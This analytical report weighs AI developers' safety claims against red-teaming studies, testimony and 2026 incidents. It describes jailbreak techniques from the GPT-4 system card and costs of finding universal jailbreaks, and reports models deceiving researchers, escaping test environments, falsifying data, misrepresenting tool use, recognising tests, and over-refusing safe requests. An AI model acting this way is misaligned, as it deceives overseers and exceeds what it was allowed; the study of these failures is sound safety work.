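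The same suspicion now extends to AI developers' warnings about their own systems. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026) asked what the companies stood to gain by announcing that these systems could endanger humanity. The question is reasonable for any company that is also helping to write the rules, but a company's motive for issuing a warning is not evidence that the warning is false.

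The political argument has stronger support in the case of red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. One exercise was a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference, and the others tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

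"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" found no agreement on what red-teaming is, so a company could accurately apply the term to very different exercises. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used each round to choose targets for the next. The testers were hand-picked specialists, crowdworkers or other language models. Two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release, whereas crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers who were short of time tended to return to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder kinds could go untested.

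Disclosure varied just as much. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published from only three of the six exercises. For one of those three, Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. The developers often did not say which fixes they made or how well the fixes worked, so outsiders could not tell whether a problem was solved.

All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suggested that the reason is structural, because an internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to make it happen. The record is consistent with that explanation, but the developers may also have fixed the faults before release. The cases are also old, and OpenAI has since shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

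Feffer and colleagues argued that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They objected to the use of the word as an assurance, not to red-teaming itself, which in every exercise had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They also conceded that companies might be doing better work in private.

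Companies partly agreed with the critics. When NIST asked for comments on red-teaming, even firms with experience of it wanted clearer guidance from the agency. That makes it harder to believe that developers kept the term vague on purpose. It also means that nobody had settled what counted as red-teaming when the White House put it at the centre of its voluntary commitments and executive order in 2023.

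### Complaints from inside the companies

Former employees can describe company practices that outsiders have to infer. At the Senate hearing in September 2024, Josh Hawley read out part of Altman's testimony to the same subcommittee the year before, including his statement that OpenAI carried out "extensive testing" and engaged outside experts before releasing any new system. Hawley asked Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, whether this was accurate.

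"I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way," Toner said, according to Hendrix's transcript. She then asked, "how much is enough?" A company can say that it tested a product whether it brought in its safety team when it first conceived the product or handed the team a nearly finished one two weeks before launch. Toner said she was describing reports from across the industry, not particular incidents at OpenAI.

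She gave two examples involving OpenAI, both already reported in the press. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board, but Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have overshadowed it, and people inside OpenAI raised concerns that the company had been unable to fully carry out its safety commitments.

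When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions about progress were right, but was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. Her judgement therefore depended, like Russell's argument, on how far methods that work tolerably well now can be extended.

Saunders was blunter, saying that OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor". He also said that hundreds of employees could at times have stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4, because of weaknesses in its internal security. A refusal rate would not have reflected these problems, even though a thief would have escaped the company's filters and monitoring and could have retrained the model to stop refusing.

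David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the senators a story that he said people used at two or more of the largest technology companies. In the story, regulators are a bear that chases a group of people and eats the slowest, so a company only needs to stay ahead of one rival. If executives do think this way, they would want to claim that their products are safer than their competitors', and that claim could be accurate even if every product in the industry was unsafe. However, Harris's experience was mostly with social media, and the story is weak evidence of how companies set their safety budgets.

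Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, explained how safety reports became attached to product launches. She and her colleagues had found that companies rewarded staff for launching things, so they introduced model cards, the forerunners of system cards. Because a model card could itself be launched, it gave employees a reason to think about harms, but it also tied the reporting of risks to the release schedule.

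David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the leading developers to work as rigorously as nuclear plants do. A week later he told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

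Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and reports his view that the failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

The dispute is over how serious the mistakes are, since OpenAI would hardly deny that learning from mistakes involves making some. Trial and error is a sensible way to find out that a chatbot lectures people about cigarettes, because that mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. Robinson pointed instead to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI did learn from the breach, but the harm fell on a company that had not agreed to take part in a trial.

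People who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of a company's staff, and confidentiality duties limit what they can prove. Still, Saunders and Robinson left more than two years apart and made much the same complaint about speed. Robinson's complaint carries particular weight because he had overseen the documents that OpenAI offers as evidence of its care. According to news coverage, he complained about haste and culture but did not allege that the documents contained false results.

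### "Not a safe AI company"

The broadest attack on a developer's safety reputation was *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It came out on 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Its signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself.

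The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, noted that they also included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The range of signatories shows how widely people distrust the company but adds little technical evidence, since many of them work in unrelated fields.

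Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) described a "disconnect" between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. According to Constantin, it charged that the company warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

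These charges do not concern refusals or red-teaming, so a model's refusal rate has no bearing on them. They matter here because harmlessness training helped build the reputation that the signatories say Anthropic is exploiting. Amodei opened his 2023 testimony with constitutional AI and red-teaming to show senators what kind of company he ran.

Anthropic has long answered the first charge as Amodei did at that hearing, by arguing that safety work needs companies at the frontier. That argument makes it consistent to warn about a technology while building it, but it doesn't explain why the company should be first or why investors should profit from the danger. The signatories said they had singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", though its rivals were in the same race. This is a fair complaint about branding, but it could mislead people about which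 company is most dangerous, because a developer that never promised to be careful would escape the criticism.

### False statements, misleading emphasis and withdrawn promises

Critics have very little evidence that companies' statements about harmlessness training were false. The closest case is xAI, which reported a near-zero rate of harmful answers for a model that did not refuse questions about sarin, and even that discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. Altman's figure of more than 99% for GPT-4 can't be confirmed from the source he cited, but nobody has shown that it was wrong.

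Toner made a more serious allegation. Hawley quoted her as saying earlier in 2024 that Altman gave OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She stood by this at the hearing and named the deployment safety board as one process she had in mind, but confidentiality obligations kept her from saying much more. Her allegation concerned what Altman told the board in private, and she agreed that his account to the Senate could be called accurate.

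In the passage that Hawley read out, Altman had said that outside experts carried out "independent audits". That phrase is open to challenge because OpenAI itself recruited the experts who red-teamed GPT-4, and most people would expect an independent auditor to answer to someone other than the company being audited. However, Toner did not single out the phrase, and "audit" had no fixed meaning in AI at the time.

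Critics can document misleading emphasis much more easily, because the evidence is in the companies' own publications. For example, OpenAI advertised an 82% reduction without giving the underlying rates, and Amodei said Anthropic had acted "to ensure" its system was not misused. Altman told senators in writing in June 2023 that a safety board reviewed major new models. If he meant the board that Microsoft had bypassed in India, his answer described the procedure correctly but left out a case in which it had failed. Toner's testimony doesn't establish what he knew about that case at the time.

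It is harder to prove that a company overstated how safe its product was. A critic would need to know how often the model failed in use and how serious the failures were, and the developer holds most of that information. Feffer and colleagues ran into this problem with red-teaming. They could show that the published accounts did not support strong assurances, but they could not show that the unpublished red-teaming was inadequate.

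Anthropic's change to its scaling policy fits neither category. In December 2023, Kaplan told senators about the policy's implicit duty to pause. According to the organisers, the company withdrew its unilateral commitment a little over two years later. Critics can document the change by comparing the published versions of the policy. Kaplan's description may have been accurate when he gave it, but the senators were relying on a rule that Anthropic was free to rewrite.

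## The reply that developers stated the limits and acted on them

Much of what critics know about the weaknesses of harmlessness training comes from the companies that use it. Developers' defenders stress this, and point out that the companies published the limits of their methods along with their models and never promised that a chatbot would do no harm. OpenAI has also held back a planned model release because of what its own tests found.

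### GPT-4's admitted weaknesses

OpenAI published GPT-4's faults together with its improved scores. In the launch version of the system card, OpenAI wrote that its models were "still quite brittle" after RLHF, and that training on people's attempts to get around refusals had not fully solved jailbreaks. It concluded that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, but underlying abilities, including generating harmful content, "remain latent". Stuart Russell made much the same point to the Senate four months later.

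OpenAI used the phrase "quite brittle" to describe models after ordinary RLHF, not the model it released, and went on to explain the rule-based rewards it had added to address the problem. In the card's abstract, it described the finished safeguards more mildly, as "brittle in some cases". It was blunter in the main technical report. Directly after giving the 82% figure, OpenAI wrote that its changes had made bad behaviour harder to elicit but that eliciting it was "still possible", so other measures, such as monitoring for abuse, were important too.

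The card also includes two jailbreaks that worked on the released model. In one, the user tells GPT-4 to answer everything twice, first as usual and then in an "opposite mode". When asked for racist reasons to exclude children from a school, the model refused in its first answer and supplied them in its second. The other jailbreak uses the system message, the standing instructions that a software company gives the model, to tell GPT-4 to adopt a misogynist's views "for academic purposes". In the current version of the card, OpenAI calls this one of the most effective ways of breaking the model. OpenAI probably would not have published these prompts if it were trying to hide the weakness.

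Some of OpenAI's other disclosures are less well known. Before post-training, GPT-4's stated confidence in its answers to a set of multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Post-training, which also taught the model to refuse, made the match much worse. OpenAI also reported that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions with and without RLHF, which fits the view that the training changes what a model tends to say but not its knowledge.

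OpenAI also thanked its red-teamers by name and added that taking part was not an endorsement of its plans to deploy the model. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the term "red team" could confuse people and said it was working on clearer language "especially to avoid false assurances". But OpenAI kept using the term, and Altman relied on it in his 2025 testimony, two years after the footnote.

OpenAI also admitted to a "US-centric point of view" in the current card's footnote about testing mostly in English, and it expected its safeguards to make mistakes elsewhere, such as labelling text hateful when it was not. It did act on this limit, reporting to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a reporting scheme for AI developers, that GPT-4o's outside red-teamers came from 29 countries.

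The broader testing did respond to a published weakness. But OpenAI told the OECD that it had done this work "before launching GPT-4o". That statement needed a caveat, because the testers were still working after OpenAI released the text version.

### Whether a caveat corrects a headline

A warning is most useful when readers can use it to adjust the claim it qualifies. They cannot use "brittle in some cases" to adjust "82% less likely", because the warning doesn't include a number. A reader of the whole card would learn that the safeguards sometimes failed, but not how long a determined person would need to defeat them. Altman's caveat to senators was just as vague.

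The warnings were easy to find. The word "brittle" is in the system card's abstract, and the sentence saying that bad behaviour is still possible comes straight after the figure it qualifies. OpenAI did better still with ChatGPT, putting its warnings about harmful instructions and an imperfect filter in the launch post itself, where ordinary users might see them, though that doesn't show how many took them in.

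A launch-day list can include only the faults the developer has found. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a limit it had not listed when it released ChatGPT. So a frank list of known limits can leave readers too confident about everything else, though the omission isn't evidence of concealment.

Some of OpenAI's early studies suggested a similar effect in GPT-4, whose hedging might lead people to rely on it too much because they came to trust its cautious manner. A company's frankness about its products may have the same effect on the public, though this is only a guess.

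Later system cards have more warnings that readers can use. In the card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI called setting accurate refusal boundaries through safety training "an ongoing challenge". On a test that combined text and images, the model avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time, but it also refused far too many safe requests. It passed the check for unnecessary refusals only 31% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4o and 96% for OpenAI's o1. Unlike the word "brittle", these figures could have helped a company choose software to answer questions about customers' photographs.

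### What developers said about more capable models

Developers mostly warned that their methods might not keep working, so the defence is strongest against the charge that they promised otherwise. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and that it was cautious about assuming that current training would produce well-behaved systems by default. It believed that greater intelligence could help to align AI far more capable than people, but conceded that this was "not yet proven". Bai and colleagues attached conditions to their hopes for AI supervision, and Kaplan told senators that Anthropic's techniques needed a lot more work.

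These statements leave the companies open to a different complaint, that they built the more capable models anyway. OpenAI had set itself a standard for this in the 2023 GPT-4 card, where it wrote that as models grew more capable, it would become critical for safeguards to reach "extremely high degrees of reliability". Beyond a safety-critical threshold, it wrote, "assurance of sufficient safety is required".

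GPT-6 Astra crossed such a threshold in September 2026 with its Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it believed its safeguards were good enough and supported this with a long system card. That statement has some value, but it is hard to say whether it amounts to the assurance OpenAI had called for, because the company never defined "assurance".

### Reasonable care

Nobody expects a carmaker to promise that its cars will never crash. The law of negligence generally asks whether a company took reasonable care, and in a 1947 case the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

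B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of that harm. On this view, a developer can know that some jailbreaks work and still be right to release its model. The question is whether it skipped a precaution that was worth the cost.

Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $5 million and lower the chance of some accident by two percentage points. If the accident would do $100 million of damage, the testing prevents an expected $2 million of harm, and the developer may reasonably skip it. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, the testing prevents an expected $200 million of harm, and skipping it would be careless. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real models. Six months of testing may have been ample for a chatbot whose typical failure was an offensive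 joke, but it would be a much weaker defence for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

On this argument, published caveats warn customers but are also a record of what the developer knew. A company that has published a working jailbreak can't later say that the attack was unforeseeable, and a court might ask why it didn't fix the fault first. OpenAI had complained in Brussels about a rule that would have penalised developers for investigating misuse. Similarly, if every admission counts against the company that makes it, companies will make fewer of them.

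In many places, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. Courts may therefore have to decide how much care they expect of AI developers.

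### One layer among several

Defenders also say it is unfair to judge developers by trained refusals alone, because the companies never relied only on them. At GPT-4's launch, OpenAI described its monitoring and bans alongside the refusals, and urged other developers to adopt several levels of defence. OpenAI was still making the argument in December 2025, when *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a short Bloomberg item, listed training models to respond safely to harmful requests alongside a "layered safety stack".

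In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explained that with several layers, all of them would have to fail for an incident to occur. If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply:

chance that an attack succeeds = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose a type of attack gets past a model's refusals 5% of the time, past a classifier 10% of the time and past later monitoring 20% of the time. If the three fail independently, only one attempt in 1,000 would get through all of them. This is why a developer can reasonably release a model whose refusals are imperfect.

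The calculation depends heavily on the failures being unrelated. If the attacks that fool the model also fool the classifier half the time, one attempt in 200 gets through, five times as many as if the failures were unrelated. There is some reason to expect overlap, because a disguised request that fools one copy of a model may well fool another. OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade GPT-4's refusals during training, and said it had also experimented with building classifiers from GPT-4.

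SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra gives the defence more support. An early version had stopped refusing certain biology requests, but the full production safeguards still blocked them, so the layers did not fail together, at least on that set of questions.

But if refusals are only one of several safeguards, a refusal rate is the wrong figure to offer as evidence that a product is safe. Customers and legislators would need to know how often harmful requests get through the whole system. OpenAI says it tests its safeguards both individually and as a whole, but the figures it advertised for GPT-4, and the one Altman gave the Senate, described the model's own answers.

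### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's sacrifices are usually better evidence than its warnings. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

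The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that during internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). The model had seemed likely to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, Gangwar called it a cancellation, and Ray (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed it would not release the model. OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 and released it seven weeks later.

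This is a good answer to critics who say that testing never stops a launch. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had led a developer to withhold a model. OpenAI had initially held back GPT-2, a much earlier model, because it feared malicious use, but it had far less to lose then than with GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercial product a few weeks from its planned launch.

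OpenAI also slowed its research. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

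OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. EconoTimes summarised the main points. A model and its safeguards now have to pass a safety review before staff can use the model outside the research environment, and another before the public can use it. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their enclosures. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows releases, but said it gives the company more confidence when it does go ahead. It said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

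All this is evidence that OpenAI responds to what it finds. It is harder to say how much the decision hurt the company, since it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. OpenAI said the training pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but the seven-week wait between the announcement and a replacement was fairly short.

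OpenAI also had other reasons to hold the model back. An agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and few businesses would want to give it access to their accounts. The company had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. These other reasons don't suggest that the safety concerns were a pretext. But customers and safety researchers wanted the same thing in this case, so the decision is little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers well and endangered everyone else.

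The reported faults also had little to do with harmlessness training as developers had described it to senators in 2023. They concerned what the model did on its own initiative, and none of the reports mentions a poor refusal rate. When testers found weak refusals in GPT-6.2, OpenAI corrected them and launched the model. That was sensible, because weak refusals are often easier to fix than a tendency to deceive. But it means the best example of a developer accepting a setback because of its findings doesn't come from a test of refusals.

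A developer may also slow a release because of outside pressure rather than on its own initiative. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns.

### Who decides when a result counts

OpenAI wrote the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, set the standard for passing and decided what to do about the result. In the parts of her statement that reporters quoted, Jain did not say what the standard was or how far short the model fell. Outsiders therefore do not know how much better GPT-6.2 Astra had to be.

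The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the company a lot of discretion. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards that a model needs, and the company's leadership "can approve or reject" the recommendations, with oversight from a committee of the board. Somebody has to have the final say, and an advisory group that can be overruled is better than none. But the framework doesn't oblige the leadership to treat a bad result as a reason to stop.

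OpenAI can also change the framework. The 2024 version limited releases and barred OpenAI from further developing a model that still scored critical after safeguards. The 2025 version replaced both fixed limits with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient. eWeek reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its rules again.

A rule is weak evidence of restraint if its author can rewrite it as a model approaches the limit, even when there are honest reasons to revise it. OpenAI says it made its framework revisable to avoid being stuck with obsolete methods, and a rule written for GPT-4o would have suited agents that break out of test environments poorly. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a launch it had wanted.

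OpenAI seems to accept that voluntary restraint has limits. It has argued that a company that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors. It has proposed shared rules requiring each developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass agreed levels of capability, but did not specify the exact threshold. In a separate policy document, OpenAI said it would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Both proposals fit the critics' view that a company's good intentions are not enough, though OpenAI blames competition while Robinson blames the company's culture.

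The defence most strongly supports the claim that developers took care. OpenAI looked for faults, published many of them, widened its testing after admitting that the tests were too narrow, and gave up a launch. Robinson and Saunders would say that it still moved too fast, but that is a dispute over how much care was enough. The claim of improvement hardly needed defending, since Russell accepted it. Developers can also fairly reply that they rarely claimed existing methods would keep future systems safe, and often warned against that claim.

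Caveats show that a product can fail, and rejecting one model doesn't establish that the others were safe enough. To establish that, a developer would need something like a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It called such arguments "an aspirational north star" and said they were hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The document is about training runs, but the difficulty applies equally to releases, and OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

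## Whether refusal rates and red-teaming predict behaviour in real use

A safety test is useful to customers and legislators mainly as a prediction of how a system will behave in real use. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that anyone who calls a system fit for its purpose is predicting its behaviour after the test, and that results from artificial conditions may not carry over to the real world. Developers and their critics disagree more about whether test results carry over than about any other factual question. The evidence is better than it was when OpenAI released GPT-4, and some of the findings most awkward for developers come from their own researchers.

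### From a failure rate to a number of failures

With a 1% failure rate, ten independent attempts have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one failure, and a hundred have a 63% chance. To keep the risk over a hundred attempts to 1%, a developer would need a failure rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

Developers have begun to report results over repeated attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker makes. The security firm Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could hijack the model, and OpenAI published the resulting estimate that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

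Failures also add up across a large number of ordinary users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose one in a thousand sends a single disallowed request in a week, and the model answers 1% of those requests:

1,200,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 12,000 answered requests a week

The "one in a thousand" figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the model fails as often in use as it did in the test. It also counts every failure equally, however much harm it does.

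Other safeguards can greatly change these results. A filter that blocked 90% of the harmful answers would cut their number from 12,000 to 1,200. If the developer closed an account after 20 attempts, the persistent attacker's chance of success would fall from 63% to 18%, at least until they opened another account. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it argued that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers throughout the chain. If an attacker needed five different answers and could try a hundred times for each, the chance of getting all five would be about 10%.

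That last calculation treats each step as a separate obstacle. A universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, removes most of the obstacles at once. For the most serious harms, the effort needed to find one is therefore a more useful measure than the share of requests a model refuses.

### Test scores compared with real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares the company's published safety tests with what happened after release. It examines "Challenging Prompts", a set of tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards. The prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The researchers checked whether the tests had correctly shown increases and decreases in nine kinds of disallowed content in ChatGPT across three changes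 of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

The tests got the direction right in 16 of 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, they were right seven times, which is about as good as tossing a coin. The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 shows how far the two measures could diverge:

| Kind of content | Failures on test prompts | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies |
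|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

On non-violent wrongdoing, OpenAI could have accurately announced that it had eliminated every failure in the test, even though the rate in real use fell by only 14%. On extremism, every model had a perfect test score, so the test could not detect that the problem had become more than five times as common in real use, though still rare. Extremism accounts for three of the six large changes that the tests missed.

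The test percentages in the table are much higher than the rates in use because the tests used hard prompts, while the last column covers all replies, most of them to people who wanted nothing forbidden. OpenAI warns readers about this difference. The errors in the direction of change are more serious, because a claim of improvement depends on the direction being right. Still, 13 cases is a small sample, and successive GPT-5 models were fairly similar. A test that cannot rank two similar models might still have correctly ranked GPT-4 above GPT-3.5.

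Williams and colleagues proposed a different kind of test. They took conversations with an existing model from users who had let OpenAI use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off just before one of the model's replies. The new model then wrote the reply, and an automated grader checked it. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations. The method got 12 of the 13 large changes right.

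The method did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method also can't replace red-teaming, because a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

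The production figures also provide a rough check on the 12,000 answered requests a week. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed content about violent wrongdoing in roughly 16 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, if 1.2 billion people each received one reply a week, about 190,000 of those replies would contain such content. The true number could be well below that, because the rate comes from one model and a filtered set of conversations, and because even a few false positives from the grader would inflate a rate this low. Even so, 12,000 does not seem to be an exaggerated guess.

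### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the dollar cost of a working attack to a determined attacker. It used an automated toolkit to send several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a category, such as biological or cyber attacks.

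According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to find an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break. The toolkit used in the tests found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that finding one with the toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000.

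The gap shows that safeguards can accomplish a lot, but also that customers can learn very little about any one product from a general assurance about the industry's precautions. FAR.AI cautioned that its figures measure the difficulty of finding an attack with its own tools, and that for some models a skilled attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A well-funded group could also afford to spend $14,000.

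Human specialists have got further than the toolkit. The red team at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same figure for GPT-5.5, probably from the same test, and said the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

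Some of the best evidence in developers' favour comes from earlier work by the AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model, using a weakness that was already public. The newer model took them more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

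This supports a claim of improvement better than a higher refusal rate does, because the testers worked for a government and adapted their methods to each model. But the institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The forbidden answers these attacks extracted were about as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards. The seven hours are therefore a delay, which is useful if the developer uses the time to spot the attacker.

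Progress was also uneven. For one model, the institute took five hours to break the protections against biological misuse but ten minutes to break those against another type of harmful request. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A developer that cites its strongest category can therefore give a misleading impression of the rest. Getting hacking advice took six hours in 2026, which suggests that strong protection has since spread beyond biology, although the models and tests differ.

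In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, credited the improvement to engineering investment rather than more intelligent models. Across the models the institute compared, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

That finding helps answer an older suspicion that safety scores partly measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow general capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present a model that is only more capable as a safer one, which the paper calls safetywashing. Resistance to jailbreaks seems largely free of this problem. If skilled outsiders find a model hard to jailbreak, its developer has probably worked to make it so, which is good evidence that the developer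 took care.

### Models that anyone can retrain

These protections depend on the developer keeping control of the model. According to the AI Security Institute, people who download an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals with basic techniques, and can switch off any separate monitoring. The developer cannot repair downloaded copies. In one comparison, the institute's experts needed 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one.

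A refusal rate for an open-weight model describes only the version its developer released, not versions that others have modified. Developers of closed models face a milder form of this problem when they let customers fine-tune their models, because fine-tuning can also introduce weaknesses.

Developers could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that safety depends less on refusals. The institute cited early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but thought it unclear how well it would work in practice.

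### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI has acknowledged that such awareness has "already influenced the results" of some behavioural tests.

The problem was prominent when Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at one high setting for reasoning length, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, this rose to 50.6%. Apollo also had only three days for the work. For both reasons, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

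Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked it to tell tests from real use. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of tests, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

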